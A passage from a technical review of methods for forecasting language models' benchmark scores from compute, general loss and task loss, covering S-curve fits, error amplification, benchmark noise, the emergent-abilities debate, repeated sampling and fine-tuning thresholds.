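| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14 | 28.96 | 15.01 | 16.80 | 79.58 |
| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.21 | 14.39 | 8.44 | 25.73 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94 | 26.06 | 16.55 | 1.92 | 81.96 |

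The forecasts for the average were very accurate, but many of the single-task forecasts were too inaccurate to be useful. For example, if a model gets 35% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast that is 80% too high predicts an error rate of 63%.

The 0.05% prediction error for RedPajama must be partly luck. The fitted curves predict an average error rate of about 48% for this model, so the forecast missed by about 0.02 percentage points. One of the 17 tasks has 32 questions, and one more correct answer on it would change the average by 0.18 points. The prediction errors of 2.94% on RefinedWeb and 3.6% for the overtrained RedPajama model are better guides to the method's accuracy.

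Forecasting scores also took more compute than forecasting loss. Gadre and colleagues had to add a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the score fit, which raised the compute from about 100 hours on an A100 graphics processor to about 1,000. The 6.9-billion-parameter model used only about 20 times as much compute as this larger set of runs. Without the added model, the error in predicting the average score rose from 0.05% to 10.64% on RedPajama and from 2.94% to 15.79% on RefinedWeb, but only from 0.14% to 0.42% on C4.

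Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model changed the single-task fits erratically. The HellaSwag error on RefinedWeb fell from 82% to 7%, but the OpenBookQA error on C4 rose from 17% to 96%. Each fit has three constants and only five or six models, so one model can change the shape of the whole curve.

Gadre and colleagues measured every model's loss on the same held-out text from C4, but their fitted values of E were 1.51 nats for models trained on C4, 1.84 for RedPajama and 1.73 for RefinedWeb. These values should be equal if E is the entropy of the test text. Each training dataset may set a different lower limit on loss, but fitting four coefficients to five runs could also produce differences this large.

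The exponential curve compensates for these differences when it predicts a score from a known loss, but they affect the estimate of the best score that any amount of scale can reach. The formula's lowest possible average error is ε − k × e^(−γE), which is 26% for RedPajama and would be 11% with the same score curve but the E fitted for C4. The data therefore supports a forecast for a somewhat larger model much better than a claim about where scores will eventually stop improving.

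### Compression and average scores

A language model with a lower loss can compress text into fewer bits. Arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives likely text shorter codes, needs almost exactly as many bits to encode a text as the model's total loss on it, measured in bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) used this connection to compare 31 public models from different organizations, with different tokenizers, architectures and training data.

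They measured loss in bits per character, which is close to bits per byte for English text, and gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens. They chose 12 benchmarks in three areas and matched each area with a different kind of text: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They used only text from June to October 2023 to reduce the chance that a model had seen it in training.

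The average score was close to a straight line:

average score = w₀ + w₁ × bits per character

where w₁ is negative. The correlation was −0.93, so the line accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores. The models' scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points, which is not much more than rewording a prompt can cause. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95.

Huang and colleagues found that loss correlated more strongly with benchmark scores when the text resembled the benchmark. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with the loss on code. For MMLU, it strengthened from −0.89 with web pages to −0.93 with textbooks. A forecaster therefore has to predict the loss on text that suits the benchmark, which limits how general the second step is.

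Huang and colleagues fitted the line to all the models they included, so their results describe existing models. They did not test whether a line fitted without the strongest models would predict those models' scores. They also studied only well-trained models whose abilities had already emerged, and warned that the result might not hold for weaker ones. If extended far enough, a straight line predicts scores below chance or above 100%, but it can still approximate the middle of an S-curve well.

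Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found that programming scores follow the logarithm of bits per character instead of a straight line. They lightly fine-tuned each model so that unfamiliar answer formats would not distort its scores, and measured compression on a large new collection of code from GitHub. On a logarithmic curve, going from 0.4 to 0.3 bits per character raises the score by 58% more than going from 0.6 to 0.5. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the weaker models would therefore underestimate the stronger ones.

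### From compute to loss to score

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, tested the full two-step forecast on separate benchmarks. They trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion. Both steps were very simple:

L = (C/C₀)^(−α)

score = w₀ + w₁ × L

The scaling law has no irreducible loss term, which would make long extrapolations too optimistic, but this one was fairly short. The 7-billion-parameter model used about 5 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 10 times.

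Chen and colleagues fitted the scaling law only to finished models, but took the data for the line relating loss to score from training checkpoints that scored at least five points above chance. A single training run could therefore supply many pairs of loss and score, while a direct fit of score against compute had only one useful point for each finished model. On most benchmarks, only three finished models scored clearly above chance.

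The forecasts were within 5% of the actual scores for the 7-billion-parameter model and within 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model on all six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered science questions, reading, general knowledge, reasoning, common sense and programming. A power law fitted directly between compute and score matched the small models better but predicted the large ones much less accurately. It is a weak baseline, because a power law cannot represent a score that stays at chance and then rises quickly.

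A change in the training recipe may partly explain the larger error for the 13-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues used about 180 tokens per parameter for models up to 7 billion parameters, but trained the 13-billion-parameter model on the same 1.26 trillion tokens as the 7-billion-parameter one, or about 97 per parameter. A scaling law based on compute alone cannot account for this change.

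Chen and colleagues also varied the share of code in the training data from 0% to 50%. The average loss then predicted scores poorly, because a higher loss on code can cancel out a lower loss on other text. Forecasts improved when they predicted the loss separately for five kinds of text and gave all five values to a small neural network. Most errors were below 10%, but those for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, were 20% to 30%. Scores on TriviaQA rose from below 12 to above 28 between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and there were too few models in that range to show the shape of the rise. When the training data stayed the same, forecasts from five losses were worse than forecasts from one.

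### Averaging over tasks and choosing what to include

The average score across tasks can change smoothly with loss even if no single task's score does. Gadre and colleagues plotted the error on each of 46 tasks against loss. The error followed an exponential curve on ARC-Easy, dropped suddenly on a set of computer science problems, and stayed near chance on MathQA. If ten tasks each jumped from 0% to 100% at a different loss, and the jumps were evenly spaced, the average would rise by ten points at each jump. A straight line would predict that average well until the last task was solved, but it wouldn't show which task would jump next.

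Averaging also cancels errors. If the forecasts for 17 tasks were each wrong by about 15%, in random directions, the average would be wrong by about 15%/√17, or 4%. This is enough to explain why Gadre and colleagues could forecast the average much more accurately than single tasks.

The smoothness of the average can depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Finnveden's data included ten arithmetic benchmarks, compared with a mean of about 4.5 per category, so the sudden rise in arithmetic scores made the unweighted average of all benchmarks accelerate sharply at the largest model. Most of this acceleration disappeared when Finnveden gave each category equal weight. Finnveden thought this was fairer but not ideal, because it counts a single unusual test of analogies as much as the eight SuperGLUE benchmarks combined.

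The choice of tasks could also make forecasts look better than they are. To measure "signal, not noise", Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of the 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. A forecaster could apply the same rule before training a large model, so the choice did not depend on how well the final forecast turned out. But the rule excludes MMLU and other difficult tests on which a forecast would be most useful.

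Gadre and colleagues answer this concern by varying the rule. With all 46 tasks, the error in the forecast average for the 6.9-billion-parameter models was below 3%. It stayed below 10% as they raised the threshold to 35 points above chance, and rose sharply only when very few tasks were left. Their result for averages therefore does not depend on that set of 17. However, the test with 46 tasks is easier than it sounds, because a task on which both the small and the large models score at chance adds almost nothing to the forecasting error. Such a task provides no evidence that the method can predict when its scores will start to improve.

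Huang and colleagues left out models instead of tasks. Alibaba's three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and the researchers excluded them from that fit because there was independent evidence that Qwen had trained on benchmark questions. The models gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable words in two mathematics benchmarks, including the test questions of one. DeepSeek's programming models also scored consistently above the fitted line on two benchmarks, but the researchers found no comparable evidence and kept them in. Excluding contaminated models is reasonable when studying how loss relates to ability, but a forecaster predicting a future model's published score doesn't know whether its developer will train it on similar questions.

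Gadre and colleagues leave predicting single tasks to future work, and other researchers later found that only 39% of tasks scale predictably. Chen and colleagues got more encouraging results on six separate benchmarks, but they extrapolated at most tenfold and tested only tasks on which some of the small models already scored above chance.

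## Predicting benchmark scores from loss on the benchmark's answers

Loss on general text often gave poor forecasts for single benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues got closer fits by measuring loss on text that resembled the benchmark. Forecasters who need the score on one benchmark now go further and use task loss, which is the loss on the benchmark's own correct answers.

### Fitting task loss

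Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in from the air, and the correct answer is "carbon dioxide". The answer is 15 bytes long, including its leading space. If a model gives it a probability of 1/8 after reading the question, the loss is 3 bits, or 0.2 bits per byte. The task loss is the average bits per byte over all the questions. It is measured only on the answers, so predicting the questions, or other text such as shopping pages, more accurately doesn't in itself lower it.

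The forecaster fits the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, with separate coefficients for each benchmark:

task loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

An S-curve fitted to the same benchmark then converts the predicted task loss into accuracy.

E has a different meaning for task loss because it depends partly on how the benchmark's answers are worded. A model that knows the answer may still divide its probability between "carbon dioxide", "CO₂" and "they take in carbon dioxide", so its task loss stays above zero even if it always picks the right option. As with general loss, E is hard to estimate from few models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted task loss against parameters for four families of released chat models. The best value of E for three of the families was zero, the lowest the fit allowed, which they took as a sign that there were too few models to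 determine it.

### Llama 3 and ARC Challenge

Meta made one of the best-known forecasts of this kind for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs. Using the best model size at each budget, it fitted a straight line between compute and the task loss on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. To fit the S-curve from task loss to accuracy, it also used the older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute and added points at higher accuracy.

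The target model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small run, and the forecast "only slightly underestimates" its accuracy. Meta's straight line has no term for irreducible loss, which should eventually make forecasts too high. Since this forecast was too low, the omission does not seem to have mattered over Meta's range.

The result is less impressive than the factor of 3,800 suggests. Many different forecasts would have looked right, as in Finnveden's check against GPT-4, because the largest Llama 3 model answers nearly all of ARC Challenge correctly. Meta also published the forecast after training the model, and for a single benchmark. Pooling Llama 2 with the new models also carried some risk, because Llama 2 had different training data and a tokenizer that averaged 3.17 characters per token instead of 3.94.

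### A ladder at 1% of the target's compute

Akshita Bhagia, Jiacheng Liu and their co-workers at the Allen Institute for AI ran a broader test, released in 2024 and published in 2025. They predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They based their predictions on a ladder of smaller models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The sixteen runs together used about 1% of the compute of the two target models. Gadre and colleagues had needed about 5% to forecast an average score.

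Both target models were heavily overtrained, with about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, so the forecast had to extrapolate in this ratio as well as in model size. Meta's line could not have done this because it was fitted against compute alone.

Bhagia and her co-workers tested their forecasts on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On four of them, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, which is often larger than the difference between two successive models that a developer wants to compare.

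Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same method and ladder on a longer list of benchmarks, including tests that require a written answer. The table gives their prediction errors for the 13-billion-parameter model as percentages of the measured value, not percentage points.

| Benchmark | Error in task loss | Error in score |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.9 | 0.4 |
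| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 1.0 | 23.6 |
| GSM8K | 5.9 | 38.6 |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The task loss forecasts were mostly good, and on most of these benchmarks the larger error came from converting the loss to a score. MBPP is the clearest case, where the forecast was off by 1.0% for the loss and 23.6% for the share of programs that worked. On SocialIQA and PIQA, the score forecast was more accurate than the loss forecast, either because the S-curve is shallow there or because the errors in the two steps happened to cancel.

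These results also qualify the earlier finding that averages are easier to forecast than single tasks. The average of all 30 benchmarks had an error of 2.3%, several times the error on PIQA or SocialIQA. Heineman and colleagues conclude that a single predictable benchmark can be a better choice than an average if it represents the ability the developer cares about.

Developers still combine the two approaches. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a task loss curve and an S-curve for each of 17 tasks. It then averages the predicted scores and multiplies the result by a constant to estimate CORE, an average over 22 tasks. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the estimate was 0.3837, very close to the measured score of 0.3865, though errors on the separate tasks may have cancelled out.

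### How an error in task loss becomes an error in accuracy

An invented S-curve for a four-option benchmark makes the amplification easy to calculate:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(10 × (L₀ − L))

Here L is the task loss and L₀ is its value at the midpoint of the curve. The slope of σ at its midpoint is 1/4, so accuracy there changes by 0.75 × 10 × 1/4 = 1.875 for each unit of loss. A task loss error of 0.02 therefore changes the forecast by 0.0375, or 3.75 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation at other points on the curve.

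| Task loss | Accuracy | Effect of a 0.02 error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ + 0.3 | 28.6% | 0.68 points |
| L₀ + 0.1 | 45.2% | 2.95 points |
| L₀ | 62.5% | 3.75 points |
| L₀ − 0.1 | 79.8% | 2.95 points |
| L₀ − 0.3 | 96.4% | 0.68 points |

If L₀ is 1 bit per byte, the error of 0.02 is 2% of the loss, and the resulting error in accuracy is 6% of the accuracy. Heineman and colleagues found roughly this kind of amplification on ARC Challenge. The ladder's average error of 6.9 points on its four harder benchmarks would correspond to an error of only 0.037 in loss near the midpoint of this curve.

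The fitted S-curve also has errors. Placing the midpoint 0.02 too high has the same effect as predicting a loss 0.02 too low. If both errors are typically this size and are independent, their combined effect is 3.75 × √2, or about 5.3 percentage points. An error in the steepness doesn't affect the predicted accuracy at the midpoint but does affect it elsewhere. With a steepness of 8 instead of 10, the predicted accuracy at L₀ − 0.1 is 76.7% instead of 79.8%.

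A forecast can therefore be accurate only because the curve is flat, as it is near chance and near the maximum. Forecasts are least reliable in the middle, where a developer would learn the most from them. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives this compounding of errors as one reason its direct fits from compute to accuracy did better than two-step fits.

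Marin's *About Delphi* describes two-step forecasts for the Delphi ladder on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the GSM8K forecast, using loss on the worked solutions and an S-curve fitted to eleven models from other developers. The curve fitted those models well. But when the researchers held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the loss forecast became slightly inaccurate. That small error made the accuracy forecast poor because the largest model lies close to the steepest part of the curve.

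Measuring the loss also introduces error that matters at this level of precision. Van Adrichem et al. and Marin both measured the loss of the same ten models, using slightly different questions and prompts, and their values differed by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at most. In the invented example, a 2% difference moves the forecast by almost 4 points.

The outside models have to be at least as good as the model being forecast, or the upper part of the S-curve is itself an extrapolation. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a laboratory training a model beyond every public one has no such models. If it fits the S-curve to its own ladder models instead, and they solve almost nothing, the forecast stays near zero.

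The choice of curve can also matter more than the quality of the data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated accuracy during the training of OLMo-3-7B. On ARC Challenge, the typical error was 13 points with an exponential curve in loss and 7 points with an S-curve. On ARC-Easy, the exponential curve was almost exact and the S-curve was off by nearly 4 points. The two benchmarks contain the same kind of question, so a forecaster would have had little reason to choose a different curve for each.

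### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which task loss leaves out. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that this dependence is a major reason scores are harder to predict than loss.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a small model answering the question about plants gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.010 and "oxygen" 0.008, so it answers correctly. A larger model has learned that the answer is probably the name of a gas. It gives "carbon dioxide" 0.020 and "oxygen" 0.025, so it answers incorrectly. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is one bit lower than the small model's, but its accuracy on this question is 0 instead of 1.

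Schaeffer and colleagues traced the problem through the steps by which evaluation software turns a loss into a score:

1. The software starts with the log-probability of the correct option, which is the negative of its loss.
2. It takes the exponential to get the option's probability among all possible texts.
3. It divides this by the total probability of the available options, so that they add up to 1.
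4. It marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share.

They applied these steps to five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the value at each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Taking the exponential does not change the order of the models, so the rank correlation stayed the same. Dividing by the total probability of the available options, including the wrong ones, cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Marking the answers right or wrong reduced the share further.

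The same order held for at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic under each of three measures of correlation. It also held for the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the options' probabilities and the right answer. This score includes the wrong options as well as the right one, and Schaeffer and colleagues found it hardly more predictable than the probability share it is calculated from. Researchers had hoped that a continuous score like this would make progress easier to predict.

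The correct answer's probability share does not determine accuracy either. Suppose the correct one of four options has a share of 0.4. The model is right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. With four options, the model is always right when the correct answer's share is above 0.5 and always wrong when it is below 0.25. In between, the result depends on how the rest is divided.

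Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations need not cancel, even over a thousand questions, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong option to another has no effect if neither is close in probability to the correct one, but can change the model's answer if one of them is. The average probability of the wrong options is therefore of little use for predicting how many questions a model will get right.

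This explains how forecasts can fail, but it does not measure how often they do. An S-curve fitted to a whole benchmark needs only the overall relationship between task loss and accuracy to stay stable as models grow. Results on individual questions can be erratic without disturbing that relationship, as the ladder's errors of under 2 points on four benchmarks suggest. Part of the last drop in correlation also comes from scoring answers as 0 or 1. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, the correlation between accuracy and compute is just 0.58, even though the results are not erratic. The drop from 90% to 40% occurs while the score is still continuous, so 0-or-1 scoring cannot explain it, and it is the stronger evidence that wrong options matter.

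Schaeffer and colleagues propose predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well. A forecaster would fit a separate trend for every option of every question, extrapolate each trend to the larger model, and count the questions on which the correct option has the highest probability. They found some support for this, since the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They did not test the proposal by holding out large models and forecasting their scores, and they left open whether such trends can be extrapolated. A benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions would need 4,000 trends, each fitted to a few noisy points.

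### Benchmark noise

Even perfect curves would leave some forecasting error, because a model's score fluctuates during training. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7% across its last 30 checkpoints, so the published score depends partly on when training stops.

They define noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last checkpoints of a run, divided by the average score. Measuring it only requires evaluating those checkpoints. To see whether it also reflects other kinds of randomness, they trained ten models that differed only in their initial parameters and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Across benchmarks, both kinds of variation correlated strongly with the noise between checkpoints, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

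Heineman and colleagues then compared the noise in the 13-billion-parameter model's scores with the forecasting errors on 30 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.65, so noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error from one benchmark to another. This doesn't mean that 43% of a typical error is noise. The noise and the error are both divided by the score, so both tend to be large on benchmarks where the model scores very low. That alone could produce some of the correlation.

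Noise in the target model's score limits how accurate a forecast can reliably be. If the score fluctuates by 1% between checkpoints, a forecast within 0.1% of the final score was partly lucky. Heineman and colleagues therefore trust an error of 2% or 3% more on a benchmark with little noise, where it probably reflects the quality of the fit. On a noisy benchmark, another checkpoint could have given quite a different error.

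Averaging over checkpoints removes some of the noise. When the researchers averaged the last checkpoints of each small model before fitting, their forecasts of task loss improved on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error on GSM8K fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, but the error on HumanEval rose from 7.7% to 8.9%. The error for the average of all 30 fell slightly, from 1.03% to 0.86%.

Removing questions can help too. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU by how widely models' scores differed relative to the noise. Together, the top 16 subjects separated models more reliably than the full test, and the target's score was less noisy. Other researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 subjects, and ten of those were among the 20 lowest-ranked, so some of the noise may come from faulty questions.

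The largest gain came from forecasting task loss without converting it to a score. These forecasts had a lower percentage error than forecasts of the usual score on 73% of the benchmarks. A developer choosing between two training datasets can often just pick the one with the lower predicted task loss. Predicting how many GSM8K problems the next model will solve still requires the S-curve to convert loss to a score.

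## Forecasting benchmarks on which small models score near chance

To fit an S-curve that predicts score from loss, a forecaster needs some models that score above chance. On a hard benchmark, every model that a developer can afford to train for the forecast may score near chance.

Such scores are of little use for forecasting, as an invented example shows. Two models trained with 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs solve one and two problems, respectively, on a 200-problem test. A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute that passes through both scores gives a forecast of 8% at 10²³ FLOPs. If the larger model had solved four problems instead of two, the forecast would be 58%.

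Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to two models' scores on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. The models were the smallest in Qwen2.5, a family of chat models from Alibaba. The curve predicted nearly 100% for the family's 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples from published results. GPT-3's scores in three-digit addition and subtraction stayed close to zero up to the model with 13 billion parameters, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

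People can also misjudge the cause of a flat curve. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that GPT-3's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance without the suggested design changes.

Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating the scores of smaller models cannot predict an emergent ability. They noted that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability emerges. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they also found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. This showed that the small models were making progress, but not at what scale their scores would start to rise.

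Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules cause the jumps in benchmark scores. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model has a loss of L nats on each token, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−5L). The table shows how this probability changes as the loss halves.

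| Loss per token | Each token correct | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 0.500 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.250 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

In the third column, the ability seems to appear suddenly, especially if the test is too small to distinguish 0.7% from zero. The last column shows the same models improving steadily.

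The researchers tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The jumps disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking it right or wrong. When they kept the original marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases others had labelled emergent used one of two all-or-nothing rules, exact match or multiple choice. Part of that share may reflect how often BIG-Bench uses those rules.

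If they are right, a forecaster can extrapolate a smoother measure or use a test large enough to detect very low scores. But someone who needs complete, correct answers still has to convert the smoother measure back into the all-or-nothing score, and many of the errors in earlier forecasts arose in that conversion.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in benchmark scores that remained when they used smoother measures. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them throughout training on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, all three models scored at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to improve. Another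 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed near chance on these four tests.

Multiple-choice marking alone does not explain the difference. RACE, a reading test, has nearly the same format as MMLU, but scores on it rose steadily. Du and colleagues think MMLU is harder because its questions require knowledge that is not in the prompt.

On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the probability of the correct answer, like accuracy, stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but this is weak evidence of progress. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that is confidently wrong has a higher, and therefore worse, score, which it can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models' scores were no better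 than 0.75.

A loss threshold would be useful to a forecaster who knew its value. With the scaling law L = E + A × C^(−α), the model reaches a threshold η at:

C = (A / (η − E))^(1/α)

Du and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for model size. The result is very sensitive to the irreducible loss, E, when η is close to E. In the earlier invented example, the required compute differed by a factor of up to 175 across three plausible values of E. If η is below E, no amount of compute is enough to reach η.

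The 2.2-nat threshold applies only to this team's tokenizer and mixture of text. More importantly, the researchers could identify the threshold only because some of their models had crossed it. Their result explains why forecasts from weaker models fail, but it does not provide a better way to make them.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, models trained with different random seeds fall into two separate groups, and only the average over many runs changes gradually. A forecaster predicting a single large run would then need to estimate the probability that the model acquires the ability.

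### Sampling until the model succeeds

If a small model's success rate is low but not zero, more attempts can reveal it. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model keep answering each question until it had succeeded r times, where r was one or two, and estimated its success rate as r divided by the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, they could detect success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

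They sampled whole answers because a programming problem has many correct solutions, and the probability of one reference solution misses the others. To extrapolate, they assumed that the loss on every token of a correct answer falls as N^(−α) and has no irreducible part. Adding up the losses of all the tokens gives:

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

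ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α × ln N

Suppose a model succeeds 0.1% of the time and −ln(success rate) halves with each tenfold increase in N. The next three models succeed 3%, 18% and 42% of the time. All four models lie on one straight line when −ln(success rate) is plotted against N on logarithmic axes, though an ordinary test would suggest a sudden jump.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They predicted the performance of the largest model in each series from that of the smaller ones. Their simpler method fitted one line to results on the whole test. Their other method fitted a separate curve to each question, because success rates on easy questions reach 100% while those on hard ones are still near zero. For questions that the small models almost never solved, they extrapolated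 the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a success rate.

| Test | Actual success rate | One line for the test | A curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, trained on the mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

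The method's best-known result is an error of 0.05% on HumanEval, but it missed by 19% on Emoji Movie. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one. Both trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest used only about 2.6 times as much compute.

Hu and colleagues studied eight tasks in which a model has to learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates exceeded the law's predictions by more and more as models grew, so a line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the large ones. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts.

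Hu and colleagues proved that needing to get several steps right, a common explanation for sudden improvement, would bend the line toward slower improvement if each step follows the law. Success rises quickly at first as the easy steps improve, but the hardest step eventually limits it. The researchers suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one which starts out weaker but improves faster takes over as models grow. A curve for two mechanisms fit the data better, but it also had more adjustable constants, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial.

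Repeated sampling doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options succeeds after four attempts on average. It also takes a lot of compute when success is rare. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, the first success takes 100,000 attempts on average and gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Averaging several of these estimates doesn't fully solve this, because the estimate 1/K, where K is the number of attempts up to the first success, is too high on average. For a true rate of 0.1%, it averages about 0.7%.

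### Fine-tuning to move the threshold

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can raise a model's score above chance when prompting alone does not. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when larger models would succeed without it. They described each benchmark by a flat line that starts to rise at a threshold loss L*:

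score = b + a × max(L* − L, 0)

Fine-tuning moves L* to a higher loss, so weaker models begin to score above chance, and fine-tuning on more examples moves it further. The researchers took checkpoints from the training of a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned each on different numbers of examples n, and fitted:

L*(n) = k × (ln n)^α + c

They then extrapolated to a very small n, equal to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

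Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of those observed in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same family, OpenLLaMA. They also repeated the fits with weaker checkpoints to see how far ahead they could predict. On MMLU, the first model above the threshold was trained with 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

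The criterion of 0.1 nats is loose compared with these factors. With Epoch AI's coefficients, lowering the loss of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by 0.1 nats takes nearly eight times as much compute. Many predictions were off by much less than 0.1 nats, but one GSM8K fit was off by slightly more, even though a fit to weaker checkpoints had met the criterion.

The researchers also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of them; the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three sizes, the researchers predicted that performance would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, for models trained on the same data. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this prediction on.

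The method predicts where the score starts to rise, but Snell and colleagues did not try to predict how high it would go. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability already there. The method also needs training examples for the task. MMLU has no proper training set, so they fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its validation questions. They expect fine-tuning to work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform.

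### Soft metrics and outside models

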